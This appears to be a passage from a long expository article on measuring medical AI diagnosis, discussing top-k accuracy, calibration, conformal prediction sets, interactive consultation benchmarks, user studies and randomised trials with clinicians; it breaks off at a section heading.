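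Tian and colleagues dealt with unclear cases more openly than most. They started with two external test sets for TORCH, of 4,520 and 12,467 consecutive cases, and removed 587 and 1,862 cases of uncertain origin. Top-one accuracy on the rest was 79.3% and 86.3%. They then calculated what the scores would be if TORCH had been wrong about every excluded case, and if it had been right about every one. They report ranges of 70.2% to 81.7% and 75.1% to 88.1%, although their own counts give slightly wider ranges of 69% to 82% and 73% to 88%. Any team that excludes cases could report such a range, because the only extra figure needed is the number of exclusions.

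TORCH has only five categories, and three of them (benign, respiratory and female reproductive) account for 90% of the test cases. A program that listed those three for every patient would have a top-three accuracy of 90%, only 8.9 percentage points below TORCH's 98.9%. TORCH's top-one accuracy of 82.6% also depends on the benign cases. For a clinic that sees only cancers, the expected top-one accuracy is 78%, as calculated earlier.

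Tian and colleagues measured survival, rather than agreement with labels, in 391 patients with cancer of unknown primary. Median survival was 27 months for the 276 patients whose treatment suited the origin that TORCH predicted, and 17 months for the other 115. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, predicted origin and number of metastatic sites. But the study was retrospective, and doctors had chosen the treatments. They may have found it easier to choose well for patients whose cancer behaved typically, and those patients might have lived longer on any treatment.

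A randomised trial avoids that problem and doesn't require knowing the true origin. One group receives treatment for the predicted origin, the other receives standard chemotherapy, and researchers compare the outcomes. Zhao and colleagues report mixed results from earlier trials of treatment guided by genetic tests. In a later phase III trial at their own centre, patients who received such treatment went longer before their cancer progressed. That trial used a 90-gene test, so its result doesn't carry over to networks that examine slides or cells. Tian and colleagues say that TORCH still needs randomised trials.

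## What a correct diagnosis in the list leaves out

Suppose a hospital has tested a network on a large set of correctly labeled cases, with no data leakage and with patients typical of its own. A top-five accuracy of 90% then means that nine patients in ten will have the correct diagnosis somewhere in their list, but the hospital still doesn't know which patients won't.

### The cost of a miss

The table shows three hypothetical models tested on the same 1,000 skin patients, 20 of whom have melanoma. A miss is a case in which the correct diagnosis is not among the model's first five.

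| | Melanomas missed | Other conditions missed | Top-five accuracy | Total cost, melanoma = 10 | Total cost, melanoma = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 90% | 118 | 198 |
| Model B | 18 of 20 | 82 of 980 | 90% | 262 | 982 |
| Model C | 6 of 20 | 54 of 980 | 94% | 114 | 354 |

Models A and B each miss 100 patients, so their top-five accuracy is the same. But a patient with an unrecognised rash can usually come back later, while a melanoma may spread in the meantime. A cost-weighted score takes this into account. If a model misses mᵢ patients with condition i, and each of those misses has a cost of wᵢ, then

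average cost = (w₁ × m₁ + … + w_C × m_C) / N

The last two columns show the total before dividing by N, where each miss other than melanoma counts as 1. Average top-five sensitivity would also distinguish A from B, but it gives extra weight to every rare condition, including the harmless ones.

A patient, a dermatologist and a hospital manager might all choose different weights, and the choice can decide which model comes first. C has the lowest weighted error total if a missed melanoma counts as 10, and A has the lowest if it counts as 50. Ordinary accuracy also uses weights, but it sets them all to 1, which is harder to defend than either 10 or 50. A hospital doesn't need to settle on an exact figure. A beats B at any weight above 1 and beats C at any weight above 11, so the hospital only has to decide whether missing one melanoma is worse than missing 11 rashes.

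Developers can also use such weights to train a model. For *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, experts drew up tables of rewards and penalties for different diagnoses and errors, and the researchers trained a network to earn the highest reward. Its sensitivity for melanoma was 79.5%, compared with 61.4% after ordinary training, while its overall accuracy stayed about the same. Comparing the two networks only on accuracy would not have shown the improvement.

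### Calibration

How harmful each kind of error is also affects what a doctor should do about a single entry in the list. If missing a melanoma is 50 times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy, a biopsy is worthwhile when the chance of melanoma is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. A doctor can apply this rule only if the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often its diagnoses are correct. For example, about 2% of the lesions given a 2% probability of melanoma should be melanomas.

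To measure it, researchers group the test cases by the probability of the first diagnosis and compare the average probability in each group with the share of correct answers. This is an invented example with 1,000 cases:

| Average stated probability | Cases | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 425 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 195 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

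Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each group. Here it is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.08. The model is overconfident, because the diagnoses it assigns 95% confidence are wrong 15% of the time rather than 5%.

Top-k accuracy can't reveal overconfidence, since it depends only on the order of the list. Developers can often reduce overconfidence by dividing all the raw scores by one number, which they choose using the tuning cases. This doesn't change the order, so top-k accuracy stays the same.

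A low expected calibration error doesn't guarantee useful probabilities either. The model in the table is right 72% of the time, so if it assigned a probability of 0.72 to every first diagnosis, its calibration error would be zero, but its probabilities would not distinguish easy cases from hard ones. Opposite errors can also cancel out within a group, for example if the model is underconfident about eczema and overconfident about harmless moles.

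### Lists that vary in length

A list of five looks the same whether the model is almost certain of the first entry or has no idea. A prediction set is longer when the model is less certain, and its developers choose in advance how often it should contain the correct diagnosis. That rate is called coverage. The usual way to build such sets is conformal prediction. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe the simplest version, which for a target of 90% works as follows:

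1. The developers set aside n calibration cases that they haven't used for training.
2. For each of these cases, they subtract the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis from 1. A high result means that the model did badly.
3. They sort the results from lowest to highest and take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. This is the threshold, q.
4. For a new patient, they list every condition with a probability of at least 1 − q.

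With 99 calibration cases, the threshold is the 90th result. If the threshold is 0.88, the set contains every condition with a probability of at least 0.12. The patient with the scaly patch gets a set of three conditions: eczema (0.48), tinea (0.27) and psoriasis (0.15). A patient whose first diagnosis has a probability of 0.93 gets a set of one. If no condition reaches 0.12, the set is empty.

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the same result were calculated for the new patient and ranked with the 99 others, it would be equally likely to take any of the 100 positions, provided the patient comes from the same source as the calibration cases. It would therefore have a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the correct diagnosis is in the set. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or badly calibrated, though a poor model will tend to need longer sets.

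*Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti, 2025) shows some sets of possible diagnoses for individual skin patients, with a target of 80%, meaning that about one set in five will miss the correct diagnosis. For one patient with squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, the set listed basal cell carcinoma at 43.9%, squamous cell carcinoma at 42.5% and actinic keratosis (a precancerous patch of sun damage) at 12.6%, so a doctor could see that the first two were almost tied. Another patient had a dermatofibroma, a harmless growth, but the set listed the same three conditions instead.

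The guarantee also averages over all the calibration samples the developers might have drawn. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that an unlucky sample can give poor coverage. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the standard deviation of the coverage a hospital gets is about three percentage points, and roughly one sample in six gives less than 87%. With 999 cases, the standard deviation is about one point.

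#### Fixed lists and prediction sets compared

Cresswell and colleagues compared the two kinds of list in a randomised trial with 450 members of the public, using non-medical tasks. Each participant received no help, a fixed list of three answers or a prediction set. The researchers matched the coverage of the fixed lists and the sets on calibration data, and the table shows the results on the test data.

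| Task | Coverage of fixed list | Coverage of sets | Average length of sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying objects in photographs | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Identifying emotions in online comments | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Classifying names in sentences | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

Participants were more accurate with prediction sets than with fixed lists on all three tasks (59.1% versus 55.4% for emotions). This is good evidence that shorter lists help when coverage is about the same, but it may exaggerate the benefit for doctors, because the researchers didn't tell participants how the model had ranked the answers. A doctor with a ranked list of five already knows which entry the model ranked highest. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) adds that a set alone doesn't show which entries are more credible. It would be better to show doctors the set in ranked order, with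 calibrated probabilities.

Whether shorter lists are worth a few more misses depends on how bad a miss is compared with a longer list. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (Akhtar and Tanveer, 2026) defines a total cost with penalties for leaving out the correct diagnosis, for each entry in the list and for referring the case to a doctor without an answer. If the penalty is 100 for a miss and 1 for each entry, a fixed list of five with 95% coverage has an average cost of 10 per patient (5 for misses and 5 for entries). Sets with the same coverage and an average length of two have an average cost of 7. Akhtar and Tanveer let the user set the penalties, since a screening programme may accept longer lists to avoid missed findings.

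### When new patients differ from the calibration cases

The counting argument fails if the new patients come from a different source. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that predict chronic kidney disease, with a coverage target of 90%. Four of the five met the target on held-out patients from the original dataset. On a second group of patients, coverage was between 21% and 25%, below the 50% expected from picking one of the two possible answers at random.

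A different case mix is enough to break the guarantee. If the sets cover 95% of moles and 70% of melanomas, and 20% of the calibration cases are melanomas, average coverage is 90%. In a clinic where half the cases are melanomas, it is 82.5%. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, showed the same effect on microscope images of tissue by changing only the proportions of the classes. Coverage also fell below the target at two hospitals that had supplied no training data. Recalculating the threshold with 1,000 labelled images from the new hospitals restored it. This is much easier than retraining the network, but every new site would have to do it.

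### Why rare diseases can fall through

Coverage is an average over all patients, so, like top-k accuracy, it can hide failures on a rare disease. If 20 of 1,000 patients have melanoma, sets that include the correct diagnosis for 900 of the other 980 patients meet a 90% target without covering any melanoma. Mehrtens and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in a test with seven skin conditions. Overall coverage met the target only because the sets covered harmless moles more often than required. Coverage was below the target for melanoma and each of the other five conditions.

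In one of Akhtar and Tanveer's tests, a standard type of prediction set included the correct diagnosis in 96.4% of skin cases overall but only 77.0% of actinic keratosis cases. They raised the actinic keratosis figure to 97.0% by using earlier cases to find conditions the sets often missed and calculating a separate threshold for each. The method can only add conditions to a set, so some of the improvement comes from longer lists.

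A separate threshold for each disease requires enough calibration cases of that disease. A 90% target needs at least nine, and a 95% target needs at least 19. With fewer cases, the position in step 3 is higher than n, and the only way to guarantee coverage for the disease is to include it in every patient's set.

*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) suggests a compromise called macro-coverage, the average of the coverage for each condition. Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber (2026), in *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees*, prove that sets can meet a target for this average if the calibration weights the conditions suitably. Macro-coverage is the counterpart of average top-k sensitivity and is fairer to rare diseases as a group. But with ten conditions, sets that always cover nine and never cover the tenth still have a macro-coverage of 90%.

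### A test on cervical smears

In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026) tested prediction sets on images of cervical smears from a hospital in rural Kenya. The networks classified small sections of each smear as normal, low-grade abnormality, high-grade abnormality or artefact. Four experts had each labelled all 438 test images, so the researchers could compare each prediction set with the experts' majority label and with every label that any expert had chosen for that image.

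They used three ways of building the sets. The basic method is the one described above. The adaptive method adds up the probabilities from the top of the list until the total reaches a threshold, and the regularised method also includes a penalty for long lists. With a target of 95%, the ranges over three networks were:

| | Basic | Adaptive | Regularised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the majority label | 89–93% | 94–96% | 97–98% |
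| Average length, out of four | 1.6–1.9 | 2.1–2.3 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Share of entries that any expert chose | 77–82% | 68–73% | 63–69% |
| Sets identical to the experts' labels | 32–34% | 26–29% | 18–27% |

The basic method missed its target with all three networks. This may be partly because high-grade abnormalities made up 4% of the calibration images but 9% of the test images. The other two methods came close to the target or exceeded it, but their sets typically contained more than half of the possible answers.

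Hagos and colleagues conclude that coverage overstates how good the sets are, because many contain categories that no expert considered likely. The third row supports this. The last row is a stricter test than necessary. The experts agreed only modestly with one another (a kappa of 0.32), so four other experts might often have produced a different set of labels.

The researchers also gave the networks images of bone marrow, for which every answer would be wrong. Sets should become longer on such unfamiliar images, but they did for only one of the three networks. A short set is therefore not a reliable sign that an image is of the kind the network was trained on.

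Prediction sets are harder to build for language models. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), researchers asked each model the same multiple-choice question several times and built the set from its answers. With a target of 90%, coverage on diagnosis questions was between 85% and 95% for three models, and the sets had fewer than 1.5 entries on average. Free text has no fixed list of options. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) tried to build sets of written X-ray reports, but too few reports matched the reference on every finding. The researchers accepted any report with an F1 score of at least 0.4 and lowered the coverage targets to 70% and 55%, which would make the guarantee too loose to be of much use to a radiologist.

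### The whole consultation

Most tests of diagnostic accuracy give the model a finished description of the patient. In a clinic, someone first has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KlinikeBench*, tested this on 333 simulated consultations written by clinicians. One language model played the patient, and the model under test had 32 turns to ask questions, order tests and record a diagnosis. To pass a task, it had to meet four criteria:

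- Its diagnosis matched the clinician's or an accepted alternative.
- It used every required tool, such as ordering a blood test or making a referral. A typical task had five.
- The details of its orders met any conditions in the task.
- It asked about every required topic, typically four. A topic that the patient brought up unprompted did not count.

Fang and colleagues tested 31 models. These four show how much the results varied:

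| Model | Correct diagnosis | All required tools | Average share of topics | All four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7% | 44.1% | 89.9% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 53.2% | 73.5% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 84.4% | 8.7% | 78.3% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 29.4% | 13.8% | 87.8% | 8.1% |

Claude Opus 5 had the best overall result but passed fewer than a third of the tasks. The 31 models averaged 73.6% for diagnosis and 13.4% for meeting all four criteria.

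#### How much of the gap comes from strict scoring

The all-or-nothing rule probably explains most of the gap between Claude Opus 5's 90.7% diagnostic accuracy and its 29.4% score. A model that uses each of five required tools 85% of the time would use all five in 44% of tasks (0.85⁵), and one that asks about each of four topics 90% of the time would cover all four in 66% (0.9⁴), if each success is independent of the others. If tool use and questioning are also independent of each other and of the diagnosis, a model with these rates and the same diagnostic accuracy would meet these three criteria in 26% of tasks. That is close to the actual 29.4%, so the score is compatible with a model that does most of what the clinicians wanted in most consultations.

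Other rules also lowered the scores. The program that checks tool use looks for the exact name of each required tool, so a different tool with the same function doesn't count. The turn limit lowered at least one model's score. In a trial on 50 tasks, Grok 4.7 met all four criteria in 22% of tasks with the standard limit and 50% with a limit of 45 turns, while its diagnostic accuracy stayed at 78%. The other four models in that trial gained two to six points, which could be chance. Fang and colleagues give no results for doctors on the same tasks. Competent doctors might fail many of them too, since they don't all order the same tests.

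Strict scoring can't explain the differences between models, because the same rules applied to all of them. GPT-5.3-codex made more correct diagnoses than GPT-5.4 but passed fewer than a sixth as many tasks. Even if some of the required tests were unnecessary, a hospital would want to know why one model ordered so few of them. The model may have guessed well or relied on clues in how the cases were written.

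Diagnostic accuracy on a complete case description can also be a poor guide to accuracy in conversation with a patient. When Fang and colleagues gave the models the patient's full intake record at once, DeepSeek-v4-pro was right in 63.9% of cases and GPT-5.4 in about 67%. When the models had to question the patient, DeepSeek-v4-pro fell to 29.4% and GPT-5.4 rose to 80.2%.

Meeting all four criteria doesn't guarantee a good consultation either. Qwen3-4B, a small model that the researchers had trained on successful consultations, passed a case of ventricular tachycardia (a dangerous fast heart rhythm) even though some of its messages to the patient were incoherent.

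### Asking for the right tests in haematology

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* tested how 32 language models gather information in 20 difficult blood cancer cases, which a haematologist wrote from scratch so that no model could have memorised them. Each case had three rounds, from the first clinic visit to the full genetic results. In each round, the models requested information and then gave a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan.

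The average score for treatment was 58.8%, between the 66.6% for diagnosis and the 43.6% for differential reasoning (choosing alternative diagnoses). Differential reasoning was the weakest of the three for every model. The models requested about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, so they often missed genetic results that doctors need to choose a treatment. Models that requested more information also had higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.69). That doesn't prove that more requests would have helped, since a better model may both request more information and score higher.

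The 23-point gap between diagnosis and differential reasoning comes partly from the scoring. For the diagnosis, a model got half credit if it named the right family of diseases but missed an important detail. For the alternatives, it had to match a whole list written by experts. If the experts listed five and the model gave only two, both correct, it scored 40%. The researchers describe this part of the test as the most subjective and the least reliable to score automatically. They still think the weakness is real, and they are probably right, because a separate assessment of the models' written reasoning also found that the models gave too little attention to alternatives.

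Leaving out alternative diagnoses matters because they determine which tests to order. A model that outputs acute myeloid leukaemia but doesn't include acute lymphoblastic leukaemia as an alternative may never recommend the test that distinguishes them. Top-one accuracy still counts the case as fully correct if the first diagnosis happens to be right.

### The case for top-k accuracy

Top-k accuracy has practical advantages over all of these measures. Researchers can calculate it from a list of ranks, without agreeing on how heavily to penalise a missed melanoma, what coverage to aim for or which questions a doctor should ask. If two teams use the same cases, the same k and the same rules for matching answers, their scores are directly comparable. Broader tests involve more judgement. When Fang and colleagues changed only the language model that decided whether required topics had come up,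 GPT-6 Astra's score on the same 50 consultations varied from 20% to 32%, while its diagnostic accuracy stayed the same.

Almost any useful diagnostic system needs to list the correct disease, which is what top-k accuracy measures. A doctor is less likely to consider a disease that isn't on the list. A wrong list sometimes leads to the right treatment, as when a patient with psoriasis gets the right cream because eczema is on the list, but a hospital couldn't rely on that. In KlinikeBench, a model can't pass a task without the correct diagnosis, so its diagnostic accuracy is an upper limit on its overall score. DeepSeek-v4-flash diagnosed 18.0% of the patients correctly in conversation, so it could not have passed more than 18.0% of the tasks, however carefully it questioned them. A hospital can therefore use a low score to reject a system before paying clinicians to write consultations and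 review the results.

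## Whether a correct list leads to a correct decision

A correct diagnosis on a list helps a patient only if someone picks it. Suppose a model lists the right diagnosis in 90% of cases and its user picks it in 60% of those. Then 0.90 × 0.60, or 54%, of the patients end up with the right diagnosis. A model that gives one answer and is right 65% of the time does better, provided its user accepts the answer.

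Users can also find the right diagnosis themselves when the list omits it. If L is the share of cases in which the list contains the diagnosis, c the share of those in which the user picks it, and r the share of the other cases in which the user finds it anyway, then

share of correct final diagnoses = L × c + (1 − L) × r

With r at 20%, the first model's users reach 56%, which is still below 65%. Top-five accuracy measures only L.

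The formula also shows when reading past the first entry improves accuracy. Suppose a model has a top-one accuracy of 65% and a top-five accuracy of 90%. A user who always accepts the first entry is right in 65 of every 90 cases where the list contains the diagnosis, or 72%. Leaving r aside, a user who weighs all five entries does better only if they pick correctly in more than 72% of those cases.

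### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy is lost between a model and its user in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios, on conditions from the common cold to a blood clot in the lung, and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the possible diagnoses for each scenario, and an answer counted as correct if it named any condition on their combined list.

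The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, and each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

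| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer included a relevant condition | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | at most 44.2% | at most 44.2% | at most 44.2% |

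The models averaged 94.9% alone and about 69% in conversation, a drop of roughly 26 percentage points, because they had less information in conversation. The participants' answers were less accurate by at least another 34 points, so c in the formula was at most about 50%.

Participants using a model were also less likely to name a relevant condition than the control group, whose odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the model users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The groups didn't differ clearly in how often they chose the right level of care.

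#### Why the right answer got lost

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and only seven of those participants mentioned further symptoms later. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could usefully answer. The models made mistakes too. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain) in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

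Choosing among the models' suggestions was just as hard. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant. Someone picking at random from the models' suggestions would expect 34.0% of their picks to be relevant, so the participants' judgement added very little.

The drop from 94.9% to 34.5% probably overstates the loss somewhat. One match was enough for a correct answer, so a model that lists several conditions has more chances than a participant who lists one or two. The participants were also imagining someone else's symptoms for £2.25, and a person with real chest pain might describe it better and read the reply more carefully. The comparison with the control group is more convincing because both groups were people answering the same questions in the same circumstances.

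The models date from 2024. Newer ones would surely do better on the written scenarios, but it is less clear that their users would. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the participants using that model got the matching scenario right.

Simulated participants didn't predict the failures either. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and it did poorly on different scenarios than people did. This is a reason for caution about KlinikeBench and other tests in which a language model plays the patient.

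Even the models working alone were much better at naming conditions than at deciding what level of care a patient needed. Llama 3 had the highest score for conditions (99.2%) and the lowest for level of care (48.8%). Someone who chose among the three models for a telephone advice line by diagnostic accuracy would have picked the one that was worst at choosing the level of care, which is the decision that matters most to the caller.

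### A model that runs the interview

If people leave out symptoms, the model can ask about them. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real patients. The researchers offered a symptom interview, built on Google's Gemini models, through the Fitbit app in the United States from June 2025 to April 2026. About 40,000 people enrolled, and 13,917 completed at least one conversation. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five interview styles. The last column compares each style's top-five accuracy with that of the open chat.

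| Style | What the model did | P value against open chat |
|---|---|---|
| Open chat | Followed the participant's lead, as an ordinary chatbot does | – |
| Fixed questions | Asked standard medical-history questions, such as where the pain is and when it began | 0.003 |
| Flexible questions | Covered the same ground but could reword questions or skip irrelevant ones | below 0.001 |
| Free interview, running list | Chose its own questions and updated its list of diagnoses at every turn | 0.003 |
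| Free interview, final list | Chose its own questions and gave a list only at the end | 0.022 |

Participants could report a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, either right after the conversation or two weeks later, and 1,228 did. SymptomAI's five diagnoses included the reported one in 77.7% of these cases, as scored by an automated judge. The figure was 72.6% on symptom surveys from 1,509 people outside the Fitbit population, who had a noticeably different mix of illnesses.

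All four styles that made the model gather information were more accurate than the open chat. Breda and colleagues put the average gain at 27.57%, which could mean percentage points or a relative increase. A relative increase, from about 59% to about 75%, fits the P values better. If the comparison used the 517 conversations that clinicians reviewed, each style had only about 100, and a gain of 27 points would have given P values far smaller than 0.022.

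How the model chose its questions made less difference. The two styles based on standard questions had a combined accuracy of 77.5%, and the two free interviews 72.1%. With about 200 conversations in each pair, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 3 points in favour of the free interviews to 14 points in favour of the standard questions. The two approaches may therefore not be equally good, but either is clearly better than waiting for the user to volunteer the right details.

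The gain from asking questions may be larger than these figures show. Before the clinical review, the researchers removed conversations that contained too little information to support any diagnosis. Open chats were probably removed more often, so those that remained would have been better than a typical open chat.

#### The comparison with clinicians

Three family physicians reviewed the 517 conversations in rotation. For each conversation, two read the transcript with SymptomAI's diagnoses blacked out and wrote five diagnoses without looking anything up. The third then ranked the three lists without knowing who had written which, and afterwards marked where the participant's reported diagnosis appeared in each. Every list had five places, so SymptomAI could not benefit from a longer list.

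The third physician ranked SymptomAI's list first in more than half of the cases, compared with the one-third expected by chance. SymptomAI also had the higher top-five accuracy, with an odds ratio of 2.56. As in McNemar's test, this ratio counts only cases where one list contained the diagnosis and the other didn't. SymptomAI's list was the correct one in about 72% of those cases, which doesn't mean it was right 2.56 times as often overall. Its lead across all cases would be 13 percentage points if the lists differed in this way in 30% of them, but 4 points if they differed in 10%.

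When the physicians were confident in their own lists, they and SymptomAI did about equally well. SymptomAI's lead came from cases where the physicians were neutral or unsure. Breda and colleagues interpret this as robustness to poor information, but they also mention a simpler possibility, that the model lists the statistically most likely illnesses for the symptoms. That is a good way to score on top-five accuracy and a sensible start to a diagnosis, but a physician in doubt would normally ask another question, which the study didn't allow.

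#### What the diagnoses and transcripts limit

The correct answer in every case was a diagnosis the participant relayed from memory. Breda and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% to 15% of clinical encounters end in a diagnostic error, and participants' own mistakes would add to that. Such errors would mostly lower everyone's score and leave the comparison with physicians fair.

Incorporation bias, however, could favour SymptomAI. Participants saw its list before they reported their diagnosis, and some may have mentioned the list to their doctor or later remembered the diagnosis in SymptomAI's words. The researchers could estimate this bias by comparing participants diagnosed before the conversation with those diagnosed afterwards.

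Only 8.8% of the people who completed a conversation reported a diagnosis. Those who did resembled the rest in age, weight and type of illness, but that similarity doesn't establish whether SymptomAI was equally accurate for people who never saw a doctor.

The physicians also depended on an interview that SymptomAI had conducted, and they couldn't follow up a vague answer, examine the patient or consult the medical record. Breda and colleagues think the effect of these limits was subtle, because SymptomAI led even on the conversations that the physicians rated as most complete. This only partly answers the concern, because a transcript can look complete to a reader who doesn't know what one more question would have brought out, and the software that filtered out unusable conversations was itself a Gemini model. The study is good evidence that SymptomAI makes better use of a transcript than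 these three physicians did, but it doesn't compare SymptomAI with a visit to a doctor.

The accuracy figures also did not depend on what participants did with the list. SymptomAI improves L, the share of patients whose list contains the diagnosis. If its users picked the right entry about half the time when it was listed, as Bean's participants did at best, a top-five accuracy of 77.7% would mean that about 39% of them correctly identified what was wrong.

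### Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator

A system can also order tests and commit to one diagnosis itself, so that nobody has to choose from a list. Microsoft's Diagnostic Orchestrator, MAI-DxO, works this way. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes the peer-reviewed study of the system, which appeared in *Science* in October 2026. MAI-DxO simulates a panel of clinical experts. It first selects questions about the patient's history and physical examination, then orders tests and, depending on the results, more tests, revising its list of possible diagnoses as it goes.

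*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a 2025 preprint, describes a simulated test based on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI system starts with a short summary and has to request all other information from a separate language model, which reveals a finding only when asked for it. The researchers record the cost of the visits and tests and whether the final diagnosis is right.

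EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main results. The first row below comes from the preprint.

| Cases | Conditions for the physicians | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, 2025 preprint | No references or colleagues | 85% | 19.9% | 4.3 |
| Complex, *Science* | No references | 83% | 22% | 3.8 |
| Complex, *Science* | Textbooks and online references | 83% | 36% | 2.3 |
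| More typical emergency cases, *Science* | | 80% | 47% | 1.7 |

The ratio shrinks as the test gets closer to ordinary practice. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* explains that the 21 physicians in the preprint were all generalists and had no access to search engines, textbooks, specialists or colleagues. In the *Science* results, access to references alone accounts for 14 points. Even there, Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians. In a hospital, a generalist who couldn't solve one of these cases would refer the patient to a specialist or discuss the case with a team, and nobody has measured how a team would score on this test.

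A lead of 33 points on the emergency cases is still large. It is probably the most useful of these results for a hospital, since its doctors see cases more like these than like a journal's medical puzzles.

The cost figures are harder to apply because the researchers estimated them from a list of simulated orders. A real hospital also pays for repeated tests, false alarms and the complications of invasive procedures. On the estimated figures, a cheaper version of MAI-DxO was 81% accurate on the complex cases at less than half the cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with. The two-point loss in accuracy is about six of the 304 cases and could easily be chance, so the saving looks worthwhile on those estimates.

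The simulation ends with the diagnosis, so it can't show whether patients would get better treatment. It also doesn't test whether doctors would accept or reject the system's answer. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO while physicians assess them independently. That study will involve real patients, but researchers will need to compare doctors who have the system with doctors who don't to find out whether it improves their decisions.

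### Randomised trials with doctors and students

Such comparisons are rare. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) identified 4,609 studies of language models in clinical medicine published between January 2022 and September 2025. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. Most of the studies without real patient data used simulated scenarios or exam-style questions.

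Two rheumatology trials are useful to compare because they had similar designs and shared several researchers. In each trial, participants diagnosed three written cases, with or without a language model.

Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 medical students for the positive trial, reported in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*. Half could use ChatGPT-4o as well as traditional resources, and the other half could use only the traditional resources. Each student gave a main diagnosis and up to four alternatives.

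The second trial, ALLIANCE, tested Prof. Valmed, a language model certified for medical use in the European Union. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that Johannes Knitza's team recruited 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists. The physicians listed up to three diagnoses per case and assigned each a probability. According to the trial's entry on Syfrah, the control group could use any resource except language models.

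| | Students, ChatGPT-4o | Physicians, Prof. Valmed |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct, with the model | 77.5% | 33.3% |
| First diagnosis correct, without it | 32.4% | 35.0% |
| Time per case, with the model | 505 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Time per case, without it | 287 seconds | 206 seconds |

The groups without a language model were about equally accurate, so the difference between the trials comes almost entirely from the groups that had one. The simplest explanation is that the suggestions differed in quality. Used alone, Prof. Valmed ranked the right diagnosis first in 33.3% of its attempts, so the physicians had little to gain by following it. The students with ChatGPT-4o did better than ChatGPT-4o alone, so they did more than copy its answers.

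They also took nearly four minutes longer per case than the control group, while the physicians with Prof. Valmed took less than half as long as their own control group. The extra time may have gone into checking. The two trials can't separate these explanations, because the participants, the cases and the models all differed.

Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Prof. Valmed's users rose from 22.2% before they used it to 33.3% afterward. But the control group's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 35.0% with ordinary resources. Without a control group, the entire 11-point gain would have appeared to come from the software.

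ALLIANCE also doesn't prove that the software has no effect on accuracy. With about 120 answers per group, the 95% interval for the difference in first-diagnosis accuracy runs from about 14 points worse to 10 points better, and it would probably be wider if it accounted for each physician giving three answers. The time saving is much more certain. A clinic might welcome software that halves the time per case without loss of accuracy, but this trial was too small to rule out a substantial loss.

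#### Listed more often, chosen less often

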